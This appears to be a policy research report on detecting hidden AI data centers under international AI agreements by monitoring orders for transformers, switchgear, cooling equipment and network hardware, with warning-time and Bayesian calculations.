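# Tracking purchases of data-center equipment other than AI chips to detect hidden AI compute

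## What does an AI data center have to buy besides chips?

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that supplies computers with electricity, cooling and network connections. Those that train and run advanced AI systems hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized processors called accelerators, or AI chips. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by restricting or monitoring the use of these chips. Parties to such an agreement would have to declare their large computing sites, and an obvious way to cheat would be to build a site and not declare it. In this report, "hidden compute" means computing capacity that its owner was required to declare but did not.

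Besides chips, an AI data center needs transformers, switchgear, generators, cooling plant and a lot of network hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips in preference to data centers. But a government that has obtained chips unobserved, perhaps by smuggling them or holding back part of an old stock, still needs a place to house them and the equipment to run them. The manufacturers of this equipment have order books and production schedules, and procurement tracking here means watching those orders for signs of an undeclared site.

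### From the power line to the chip and out again

*Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) traces the fairly standard route that electricity takes from the grid to the chips. A large site usually connects to a transmission line at 138 kilovolts or more, because a higher voltage carries the same power with less current and so loses less of it in the cable. The loss grows with the square of the current (P = I²R, where I is the current and R is the cable's resistance). Going from 230 kilovolts down to 33 raises the current about sevenfold, which would multiply the loss in the same cable nearly fifty times. Designers therefore keep the voltage high until the power is close to the machines.

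A large power transformer in a substation on or beside the site first steps down the voltage. These transformers typically handle 50 to 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), and one MVA is roughly one megawatt. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a campus with a peak demand of 150 MW, which could use two 80 MVA transformers, or three if the operator wants a spare. Manufacturers generally build them to order because transmission lines differ.

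Power from the substation passes through switchgear, metal cabinets of breakers, switches and meters that divide the supply among buildings and cut off a circuit when there is a fault. Much smaller transformers, of 2.5 or 3 MVA, then lower the voltage to about 415 volts just outside the computer halls. Each of these transformers normally has a diesel generator of the same rating beside it. Fully backing up a 150 MW load would take 50 to 75 generators of 2 to 3 MW each, not counting spares. A generator takes about a minute to start, so an uninterruptible power supply, essentially a cabinet of electronics with a bank of batteries, carries the load until then.

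Some sites have captive power, meaning generation built for that site alone, usually gas turbines or engines. Their operators must also order this equipment, and may need a grid connection only later or for backup.

The number of each item a builder orders depends on how much failure the operator will tolerate. If a site needs ten transformers, a design with one spare requires eleven and a fully duplicated design requires twenty. Large commercial data centers commonly keep one spare transformer or generator but duplicate the equipment that distributes power inside the building. The operator of a secret training site might well accept more interruptions and buy less equipment.

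Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. In many H100 servers, fans blow air over the chips. Nvidia's later GB200 systems pack up to 130 kW into one rack, too much for air alone, and need liquid piped directly to the chips. A coolant distribution unit, a pump and heat exchanger in one cabinet, circulates that liquid between the racks and the building's own cooling plant. Outdoors, chillers (large refrigeration machines) or cooling towers (which evaporate water) get rid of the heat. The choice between them greatly changes what equipment a data center has to buy. The research institute Epoch AI, which catalogs AI data centers from satellite images and permits, estimates in its *Methodology* that seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha can remove about 210 MW of heat. In *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers for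 roughly 200 MW at the AI company xAI's Memphis site.

The remaining chain of equipment carries data. Training a large model splits one calculation over thousands of chips, which repeatedly wait for results from one another. This is why Uptime Institute describes the work as needing extreme bandwidth and very short delays. The lowest layer of network switches connects to the servers, and the layers above connect switches to one another. A switch with more ports (a higher radix) serves more chips, so a cluster needs fewer switches. Copper cable works up to about three meters. Beyond that, the signal usually travels as light through glass fiber, with an optical transceiver at each end converting between electrical signals and light.

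A large cluster needs many optical transceivers, but the number depends on the network design. For a cluster of about 100,000 H100s, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) counts 98,304 transceivers on the server side of the lowest network layer alone, one per chip. Using transceivers with two ports halves that number. Placing the switches in the middle of the racks, where copper cables can reach the servers, removes the need for optics on those links.

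Data-center builders do not order high-bandwidth memory (HBM) separately, because it comes inside the accelerator's package, as stacks of memory chips beside the processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. The firms that design and assemble accelerators buy HBM, so an unexplained shipment is a sign that someone is producing chips, possibly far from any construction site.

### A reference facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents

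How much any of these orders stands out depends on the size of the site. The example from here on, called the reference facility, is a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents that draws 150 MW. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI calculates a site's H100-equivalents by dividing the peak rate at which its chips can perform 8-bit operations by the rate of a single H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second.

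The figure of 150 MW comes from Patel and Nishball. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server (ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies) adds about 575 watts per chip. That makes 1,275 watts per chip, or 127.5 MW for 100,000 chips. Storage, switches, transceivers and other equipment add roughly a tenth, for a total near 140 MW, which Patel and Nishball give as about 150 MW.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for the other computing equipment. With the same 1,275 watts per chip, that gives 145 MW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put a cluster of 20,840 H100s at 25.9 MW, which scales to 124 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) also gives about 150 MW, but the figure comes from Patel and Nishball, so it isn't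 an independent check. The spread between roughly 125 and 150 MW comes from differences in how much supporting equipment each calculation includes, plus some rounding, and not from serious disagreement about the chip's power.

These figures cover only computing equipment ("IT power") and exclude cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes that a site's total capacity exceeds its IT power by 20 percent at the largest cloud companies and by 40 percent elsewhere, which would put the reference facility at 180 to 210 MW. Patel and Nishball's own estimate of yearly consumption, 1.59 terawatt-hours, averages about 180 MW. But Epoch AI also reports that data centers on average consume only 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, which would be about 110 to 170 MW here. So 150 MW is a reasonable estimate of such a site's typical draw, but somewhat low for the load its transformers and chillers must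 be able to handle.

In Epoch AI's cost model, a data center with 150 MW of IT power costs about $5.7 billion. Servers and network equipment make up $3.9 billion of that, and the other $1.8 billion pays for the building, land, utility works, and electrical and cooling equipment.

Newer chips need less of this equipment for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or about 119 MW per 100,000. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 44 MW per 100,000. A government with access to those later chips could match the reference facility's computing capacity with about a third of the transformers and cooling plant. A government that had to rely on older or less efficient chips would need more.

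### The order of purchases

Builders seldom publish their purchasing schedules, so outsiders have to infer the sequence from milestones they can date. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the data centers in Epoch AI's data start operating between just over a year and about 3.6 years after construction begins. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI assumes that a data center first operates 150 days after its roof is completed, the usual time for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. It also assumes that chips are deployed about three months after they are sold.

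For a site that takes two years to build, these numbers suggest something like the following.

| Months before first operation | On the site | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 24 | Choice of site; request for a grid connection or plan for captive power | Orders for large power transformers, high-voltage switchgear and any gas turbines |
| 24 to 18 | Land clearing and foundations | Orders for backup generators, smaller transformers, further switchgear, and chillers or cooling towers |
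| 18 to 5 | Shell, roof and substation go up | Delivery of heavy electrical and cooling equipment; orders for batteries, coolant distribution units and network hardware |
| 5 to 0 | Interior fit-out and testing | Delivery of racks, coolant distribution units, switches, transceivers and, about three months before operation, accelerators |

Only the positions of the land clearing, the roof and the arrival of the chips come from Epoch AI's milestones. The positions of the other orders are inferred from when crews must install the equipment, and they will shift with each item's lead time (the time from order to delivery). The transformer belongs near the top because it is custom-made and, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, operators can order it in advance as part of their planning.

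Connecting to the public grid can delay the start much further. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* cites an average wait of four years in the United States, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the shell. The wait includes the time the utility needs to buy its own equipment, so a transformer order may be in a power company's name even when the data center's owner is paying for the substation.

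Using an existing building shortens construction because the shell is already there. xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis on March 7, 2025, for its Colossus 2 site. By August 22, less than six months later, 119 chillers were in place, according to SemiAnalysis's count. Using the warehouse largely eliminated the months when cranes and fresh concrete would have revealed the project, but xAI still had to obtain the chillers.

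A builder also cannot leave the choice of chips until the end, even though the chips arrive last, because the power density of the racks determines the cooling and much of the electrical layout. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta demolished a building under construction because its older, low-density design did not suit the new generation of AI hardware.

Equipment orders are useful evidence because they come before the things a satellite can see. Epoch AI tells AI data centers apart from warehouses and factories by three features: cooling units outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation. All of this equipment has to be ordered, built, shipped and installed before it shows up in an image.

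### Supplier information in published verification proposals

Information from suppliers has a small place in the literature on verifying AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main layers of verification, including security features in chips, devices that monitor chips from outside, and programs for whistleblowers. It lists "Information from data center suppliers" as one of 15 supplementary mechanisms, and explains in two sentences that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden sites, since data centers contain many specialized components besides chips.

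Baker and colleagues call a mechanism supplementary if it seems highly limited in scope or if a violator could clearly get around it. But they add that getting around one mechanism may trigger another. In their example, a government hides a data center under water to escape satellites, but then has to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centers, and the company's employees might talk. A government that avoids the established transformer makers could run the same risk, because it has to bring a new firm into the secret.

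*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes ten verification methods. One is to search customs records of imports and exports for unusual movements of critical hardware, equipment or raw materials into a region, beyond what its declared facilities need. A related method would have banks flag large purchases of specialized AI hardware. The customs method is worded broadly enough to cover switchgear or chillers, but it is clearly aimed mainly at chips, since the evasions the paper lists are making chips domestically and using older ones.

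*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals, including those of Baker and Wasil and their colleagues, by the task each policy serves. Fifteen kinds of policy keep monitored chips from breaking the rules, and 11 keep new chips from ending up in unmonitored hands. Only eight find capacity that is already hidden, and these include satellites, power monitoring, whistleblowers and tracking researchers' employment. The paper doesn't list purchases of data-center equipment as a separate kind of policy, even though Baker and colleagues had listed supplier information the year before. It does mention sales records in passing as a way to locate facilities.

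The number of categories is a crude measure of attention, and the imbalance has a reason. If every new chip went into a monitored site, hidden facilities could hold only chips that existed before the agreement, so inspectors would search for them in its opening phase. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification as a whole depends on finding hidden capacity, and they warn that progress on this may be harder than on the other two tasks. None of these three papers explains which equipment an inspector should watch, or how an order for a hidden site would differ from the thousands that factories, hospitals and ordinary data centers place every year.

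## What makes a purchase a useful warning sign?

Wasil and colleagues write that verification should ideally give "early and reliable warning signs". They call a sign early if it comes before a country gains any meaningful advantage from breaking the agreement, and reliable if it would very probably reveal a violation. An equipment order also has to stand out from those of innocent buyers, such as factories, or investigators will spend their time on false leads.

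Six properties of an item affect how well its orders meet these requirements.

| Test | What it measures | Orders are more useful when |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Time from placing the order to delivery | Buyers must order long before they need the item |
| Number of suppliers | How many firms can make the item | A few firms make nearly all of it |
| Specificity | How far buyers use the item for AI data centers and for little else | Few other buyers want it |
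| Ease of substitution | Whether a different item can do the same job | There is no practical alternative |
| Ease of storage | Whether a buyer can stockpile the item for years | It deteriorates or soon becomes obsolete |
| Traceability after sale | Whether anyone can find out where the item went | It has a serial number, and the maker's staff start it up and service it |

The number of suppliers matters because inspectors would need access to each one's order records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce high-bandwidth memory. Diesel generators and air-cooled chillers have many more suppliers, and inspectors would also need records from distributors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says computing power is attractive to regulate because outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny it to particular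 users, and because its supply chain is inelastic, meaning that output cannot quickly expand. This list describes chips, and much of it does not apply to the equipment around them. For example, a government could not easily deny chillers to everyone who might use them to cool computers.

A builder can avoid placing a revealing order by substituting other equipment or using equipment stockpiled earlier. An inspector who watches only cooling towers, for example, will miss a site that uses air-cooled chillers. Most of this equipment is easier to stockpile than chips are. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so accelerators stored for two years would be about 2.6 times less efficient than new ones. A transformer loses far less of its value in that time, and a government that expected an agreement could buy a few extra beforehand.

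A serial number identifies a machine, but someone has to visit the machine and read the number to confirm where it is. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how a few treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia used serial numbers to help detect the diversion of missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, uses them to follow fuel assemblies. With heavy equipment, the manufacturer's engineers may read the serial number, because they often test and start the machine on site (commissioning) and return for years under a service contract. Equipment that the buyer's own staff can install involves no such visits, and resale through a dealer may make any equipment untraceable.

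Governments can also check deliveries themselves. Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, which covers commercial arms sales, to AI hardware. Under Blue Lantern, officials check transactions before granting a license, before shipment and after shipment. Only the post-shipment check can establish where the goods ended up.

### Why scarcity is not enough

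Large power transformers and high-bandwidth memory are both hard to get when demand is high, but unexplained orders for the two mean quite different things.

A purchase is a more useful warning sign when it has fewer innocent explanations. Large transformers have many, because utilities, factories, wind farms and cryptocurrency mines all buy them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. That averages 75 MW each, half the draw of the reference facility, and individual sites reach 500 MW. An inspector who hears of an unexplained order for an 80 MVA transformer therefore learns little more than that somebody is connecting a large load. High-bandwidth memory, by contrast, goes mostly to accelerator makers, so an order from a company with no declared chip production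 has few innocent explanations.

Specificity also depends on where an item is going. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43 percent of US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of buildings that size or smaller. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in roughly 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers beside a building that small would be odd. An order with a delivery address and a floor plan can therefore be much better evidence than the same order without them.

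### Calculating the warning time

Warning time runs from the moment an observer recognizes a suspicious order to the moment the facility starts running:

warning time = lead time + installation time − recognition delay

Installation time here means the time from delivery to first operation. Recognition delay means the time from when the buyer places the order until the observer has noticed it and understood what it is probably for.

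Suppose a large power transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive, which is a realistic wait in a busy market, and another 12 weeks to install and connect. If the observer needs 26 weeks to recognize the order, the warning time is 128 + 12 − 26 = 114 weeks, or more than two years. This assumes the site can start operating as soon as the transformer works. If the builder is still waiting for chips or cooling equipment then, the observer has longer.

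If the builder instead takes an identical transformer from a warehouse, the lead time is zero and the sum becomes 0 + 12 − 26 = −14 weeks. The site has been running for 14 weeks by the time the observer works out what happened, so there is no warning. If the builder filled the warehouse before the agreement began, there may be no recent order to find.

An inspectorate has the most control over the recognition delay. If suppliers report their orders every quarter, an order can be 13 weeks old before anyone outside the company sees it. Matching it against known construction projects and questioning the buyer could easily take another 13 weeks. Monthly reports and a register of declared projects would shorten both steps.

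Nuclear inspectors make a similar calculation. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's guideline that detection time should roughly correspond to conversion time, which is the time it takes to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Conversion time excludes moving the material and assembling the weapon, so a little time remains even if detection takes the full period. The data-center equivalent of conversion time is lead time plus installation time. A recognition delay of that length would leave no warning time. An AI agreement would therefore need a stricter standard than the IAEA's to give governments any time to demand an inspection and act on it.

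### Why long lead times may not last

In a boom, most of a transformer's lead time is spent waiting for a place on the production line. As an illustration, a lead time of 128 weeks could consist of 88 weeks of waiting, then 40 weeks of design, manufacture, testing and shipping. A factory that completes two transformers a week has an 88-week queue when 176 orders are ahead of the new one.

An agreement that cut legal data-center construction would reduce demand and shorten the queue. If new orders fell to one a week while the factory kept completing two, the backlog would shrink by one a week and disappear after 176 weeks. Cancellations would speed this up. If customers cancelled half the backlog on the day the agreement was signed, the wait would immediately fall from 88 weeks to 44. With no queue, the lead time would be 40 weeks and the warning time 40 + 12 − 26 = 26 weeks, less than a quarter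 of the original 114.

Unfortunately, an AI agreement would shorten lead times most for the equipment most specific to AI data centers. Utilities and factories would keep ordering large transformers, which would maintain some of the queue, but equipment bought almost entirely for AI data centers would lose most of its customers. Lead times measured in the mid-2020s are therefore a poor guide to how much warning an inspector would get a few years into an agreement.

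Having fewer legal orders would partly compensate for the shorter queue, because inspectors could examine each order sooner, reducing the recognition delay, and a hidden builder's order would make up a larger share of the total. Manufacturers might also close production lines, which would keep the queue from shrinking as far.

### How much one suspicious order proves

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. Its simplest form uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

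odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

A signal's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the order serves a hidden site, divided by the probability of seeing it if the order does not. Suppose builders of hidden sites order through a newly formed company half the time, and other buyers do so one time in ten. The likelihood ratio of that signal is then 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

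Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in every 1,000 unexplained orders (those that an inspector cannot match to a known project) serves a hidden site, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. One signal with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 999, a probability of about 0.5 percent. Inspectors who followed up every order with that signal would visit about 200 buyers for each hidden site they found. Three independent signals of the same strength multiply the starting odds by 125 (5 × 5 × 5), which raises the probability to about 11 percent. Inspectors who followed up only orders with all three signals would visit about nine buyers per hidden site.

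A probability of 11 percent would not justify a public accusation, but it is enough to justify calling the supplier or asking to see the building. Baker explains that nuclear treaties often let verifiers follow up on such suspicions by asking for more information, and that some allow inspections at nearly any location in a country.

The least certain number in this calculation is the starting one, the share of unexplained orders that serve a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten give 335 to 1,325 from the same survey, which they note is probably an undercount. These data centers order equipment repeatedly, as do cryptocurrency mines and heavy industry, while there might be only one hidden site, or none. If only 1 unexplained order in 10,000 serves a hidden site, an order with the same three signals has about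 a 1.2 percent chance of serving one, instead of 11 percent.

### Signals from the same project

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the signals are independent within each group, meaning that one signal does not make another more likely among innocent buyers or among hidden builders. Orders from a single construction project are far from independent.

Suppose an inspector learns that an unknown company has ordered a large transformer, and treats this as a signal with a likelihood ratio of 5. This raises the probability that the company is building a hidden data center from 0.1 percent to about 0.5 percent. The inspector then finds that the company has also ordered high-voltage switchgear and backup generators. These orders add little evidence, because a company that buys a large transformer for an ordinary factory needs switchgear almost as surely as a hidden data center does,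 and may well want generators too. Once the inspector knows about the transformer, the likelihood ratio of the other two orders is close to 1, so the probability stays near 0.5 percent. Multiplying by 5 again for each order would wrongly raise it to 11 percent.

The later orders add information only where hidden AI sites and innocent buyers would buy different things. Suppose, again for illustration, that 80 percent of hidden AI sites order coolant distribution units in bulk and 4 percent of factories do, so the likelihood ratio against a factory is 20. If 80 percent of declared AI data centers also order them in bulk, the ratio against a declared data center is 1, and the order doesn't help tell the two apart. When the innocent buyers are half factories and half declared data centers, 42 percent of them place such orders, and the overall ratio is 0.80 / 0.42, or about 1.9.

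Inspectors can recover most of the lost information by setting aside orders they can match to declared data centers, once they confirm that the equipment arrived there. The remaining orders come from factories, other ordinary customers and possibly a hidden site, and among those buyers the ratio is 20 again.

Evidence from outside sales records is also more likely to be independent. A satellite image of an unfinished building or a statement from a former employee can fail for different reasons than a sales record. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from the position that every verification tool is imperfect and that inspectors should combine tools that make up for one another's weaknesses.

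A contradiction in the paperwork can matter more than the goods themselves. Baker quotes an IAEA report on Syria, which very likely tried to build a secret nuclear reactor. Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. The Syrian agency also stopped the remaining deliveries after the suspected reactor building was destroyed. Either stated use could have been innocent, but an honest buyer has less reason to give two different ones. However, the building was already gone when the deliveries stopped, so the contradiction helped explain the site but gave no warning of it.

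### Comparing deliveries with declared stocks

Inspectors can also look for missing equipment without first finding a suspicious order, by using a material balance to compare what suppliers delivered with what declared sites contain. This is particularly useful against diversion, where a builder orders equipment through a legitimate data center and then moves some of it elsewhere. Each order has a plausible customer, so the orders alone may not look suspicious.

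The method comes from nuclear accounting. US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* defines the gap as the difference between the stock that the records imply and the stock that inspectors find:

gap = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a country's declared data centers begin the year with 400 large power transformers. Suppliers deliver 60 more and operators scrap 10, so there should be 450 at year's end. Inspectors count 447. The three missing units would be enough to supply the reference facility and leave one spare. The Department of Energy states that for items that can be counted individually, the gap should be zero, and that any other result indicates a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that should be investigated.

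Bulk materials are harder to account for than separate items because every measurement has an error. Nuclear Engineering International gives a relative uncertainty of 1 to 10 percent for instruments that measure nuclear material without taking a sample, and typically 0.1 to 1 percent for physical and chemical analysis of samples. Data-center equipment comes in countable units, but national totals would still contain errors because dealers resell machines, operators store spares, and some deliveries are in transit during the count. Records may also give a shipment's total capacity but not the number of units.

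Suppose suppliers' records show deliveries of 10,000 MW of cooling equipment and inspectors find 9,850 MW at declared sites. The missing 150 MW would be about enough for the reference facility. If each total has an independent random error of 1 percent (one standard deviation), or about 100 MW, the error in the difference is √(100² + 98.5²), or about 140 MW. A gap of 150 MW or more would then appear about one time in seven even with no diversion. If each error were 0.2 percent, the error in the difference would be about 28 MW, and the same gap would be very hard to dismiss as measurement error.

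Some errors remain no matter how much equipment is counted. A chiller's capacity falls on hot days, so if suppliers rate their machines at a lower outdoor temperature than inspectors use, some capacity will seem to be missing at every site in the country.

A balance also requires a list of everyone who legitimately holds the item. Such a list is manageable if nearly all the buyers are AI companies that already have to make declarations, which makes high-bandwidth memory a natural candidate for the method. For ordinary chillers or transformers, the inspectorate would also have to count the equipment in hospitals, hotels and power companies, and few governments would agree to that for the sake of an AI treaty.

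Even for AI chips, public records leave a large gap. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million untraced. That is ten times the number of chips in the reference facility, which would hold about 0.5 percent of the world total. These figures come from public sources, without inspections or compulsory reports, so a treaty body should be able to trace considerably more chips.

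A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-Chinese agreement, quotes the project's estimate of how much computing capacity China could divert. If China began a year before the deal and both sides were competent, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (an 80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The estimate comes from a model, and the post acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects. But if it is roughly right, a balance with an error of 1 percent would miss much of this range.

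Mandatory declarations would narrow the gap partly by making a lie more complicated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes using purchase records to check whether companies have reported all their chips. It argues that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Baker similarly notes that nuclear declarations force a dishonest state to tell much more detailed lies. To hide a diversion, the state would have to make its false site inventories match the records of suppliers, some of them abroad.

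However, a balance of deliveries usually comes too late to serve as a warning. Inspectors can notice that a machine is missing only after the supplier has delivered it, so the lead time between order and delivery no longer helps them. If installation takes 12 weeks, the hidden site will already be running by the time of any count made more than 12 weeks after delivery, and an annual count would often be later than that. Inspectors could instead compare new orders with companies' declared construction plans. This would restore the earlier warning, but it would also introduce errors because buyers change and cancel orders.

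## Do orders for transformers and switchgear give early warning?

A data-center builder has to order a large power transformer early and give the manufacturer technical details of the site. How much warning this order gives depends on how long delivery actually takes and on whether an inspector can distinguish the builder's order from those of the many other buyers.

### From specification to delivery

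The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) describes buying a large power transformer as a long process. The buyer checks which manufacturers are qualified, then asks those that are to bid on a written specification. The winner designs the transformer and buys the materials. Copper and electrical steel account for more than half the total cost.

The specification ties the transformer to a site through its voltages, rating and impedance. The voltages must match the transmission line on one side and the site's own network on the other, and the rating in MVA must cover the load. Impedance is the transformer's internal opposition to current, given as a percentage. A 100 MVA transformer with an impedance of 10 percent can feed a short circuit with at most ten times its rated current, or about 17,000 amperes at 34.5 kilovolts. At 5 percent the current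 could be twice as high, and the site's switchgear might not be able to interrupt it. Impedance also determines how transformers connected in parallel share a load. If two otherwise identical transformers have impedances of 8 and 12 percent, the first carries 60 percent of the load.

To build a transformer, workers stack thin sheets of electrical steel into a core, wind copper conductors around it, dry the assembly, and seal it in a tank of oil. Engineers then measure the transformer's impedance and losses and apply high-voltage pulses that imitate lightning. Customers often send their own engineers to watch these tests, so the manufacturer's staff may meet the people behind the order.

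Large transformers weigh roughly 100 to 400 tons, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The maker usually drains the oil and removes the outer parts before shipping, and a crew reassembles and retests the transformer on site. Bazilian and Baker report in *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid* that the need for heavy-load railcars can add months. A builder hiding a data center can give a false company name, but someone still has to haul the transformer to the real site.

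Manufacturers rarely repeat a large transformer design. ARPA-E (2026), the US government's agency for advanced energy research, puts the average at about 1.3 units per design. An order for three identical units is therefore larger than usual, although it could come from a utility with several similar substations rather than a data center.

A transformer is less closely tied to a particular site than these details suggest. A government that controls its own land can choose a transformer with common voltages and then look for a suitable site. Data-center companies are also becoming less particular about design. Andreas Schierenbeck, the chief executive of Hitachi Energy, says in *Electric grid transformer delays show no sign of easing* (McDonnell, 2026) that technology companies are willing to accept standardized equipment. If standard designs spread, inspectors will learn less from a specification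 about where the transformer is going.

### What the reference facility would order

Transformers have to carry apparent power, measured in MVA, which is the useful power in megawatts divided by the power factor. At a power factor of 0.95, a 150 MW load comes to 150 / 0.95 = 158 MVA. Three 100 MVA transformers would supply this with one spare, because any two can carry 200 MVA.

Cooling and electrical losses would raise the site's capacity to between 180 and 210 MW on Epoch AI's assumptions, or 189 to 221 MVA. Two 100 MVA transformers could not carry 221 MVA for long, so the operator would have to buy a fourth transformer or do without a spare.

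The U.S. Department of Energy defines a large transformer as one rated at 100 MVA or more. An inspectorate that copied this threshold would miss a builder who ordered 80 MVA units. The inspectorate could set a lower threshold or add up the capacity that each buyer orders.

The smaller transformers inside the campus are a different product. If each is rated at 2.5 MVA and runs at 80 percent of that, the facility needs 158 / (2.5 × 0.8) = 79 of them. Cooling and losses raise the number to between 95 and 111. Full duplication would double these numbers.

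Buyers can choose these units from standard designs, and many more companies make them. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* cites a count of 34 manufacturers in the US market for distribution transformers, the general class of smaller transformers installed near customers. One 2.5 MVA transformer could serve a hospital or a shopping center. An order for 79 of them to one address would have far fewer explanations, but a builder can avoid that pattern by ordering through several contractors or dealers.

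The site also needs switchgear at three voltage levels. On the high-voltage side, each large transformer needs at least one circuit breaker, and the incoming lines need more. If each medium-voltage circuit feeds ten small transformers, 79 small transformers need eight circuits, or 16 with duplication. Each small transformer also has a low-voltage switchboard. A hidden builder can vary the layout but needs some switchgear for safety. An order for transformers with no matching switchgear would therefore suggest that the builder has a second supplier or existing stock.

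### How long buyers wait

Estimates of how long buyers waited for transformers before the current shortage vary widely. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) puts the wait at only months as recently as 2020. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for domestic manufacturing, gives 24 to 30 months for high-power transformers before 2020. In 2014 the US Department of Energy wrote that the wait could exceed 20 months if a manufacturer had trouble obtaining parts or materials.

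News reports in November 2026 gave a shorter lead time for transformers before the increase. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that lead times rose in four years from about six months to more than two years. It gives these figures alongside a Johns Hopkins University study, *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026), which mentions a fourfold increase but doesn't separate transformers by size. The Congressional Research Service attributes the same two-year wait and fourfold increase to a February 2024 laboratory report on distribution transformers. So the six-month figure probably describes smaller units, and one to two years is a more plausible normal wait for a large one.

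Most of the later averages come from Wood Mackenzie, a consulting firm that surveys the industry. NIAC cites the firm's estimate that transformer lead times rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports that Wood Mackenzie's averages for the second quarter of 2025 were 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units, which raise the voltage of a power plant's output for transmission.

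Reports from 2026 include longer waits, but mostly as upper limits. In May, pv magazine cited PwC analysts who put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years. In November, Garland (2026) wrote in *America's grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* that delivery can take more than three years. A Hitachi Energy representative told Utility Dive that transmission-scale units take three to six years, with specialized ones taking longest. None of these figures shows that the average kept rising after 2025. A 2026 Wood Mackenzie outlook summarized by the American Public Power Association gives 18 to 36 months for equipment generally, a range that includes the earlier 128 weeks.

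Waits for switchgear depend heavily on voltage. Bazilian and Baker report a wait of 151 weeks for high-voltage circuit breakers in late 2023, about double the wait before the pandemic, which implies an earlier wait of roughly 75 weeks. POWER reports an average wait of 44 weeks for switchgear in the second quarter of 2025, but doesn't separate voltages. Medium-voltage switchgear prices have risen about 50 percent since 2021, which suggests that this equipment became scarce too but does not show how long buyers used to wait.

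The warning times below assume 12 weeks of installation and 26 weeks to recognize the order, as in the earlier transformer example.

| Order | Lead time (weeks) | Warning time (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2021 average | 50 | 36 |
| Power transformer, second quarter of 2025 | 128 | 114 |
| Generator step-up unit, second quarter of 2025 | 144 | 130 |
| Large transformer, four-year case | 208 | 194 |
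| High-voltage circuit breaker, late 2023 | 151 | 137 |
| Switchgear, second quarter of 2025 | 44 | 30 |

If a transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive, a builder must order it about 32 months before the site starts running. For a site that takes two years to build, the order comes well before anyone clears the land. Builders can order medium-voltage switchgear after construction has started, so those orders are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one.

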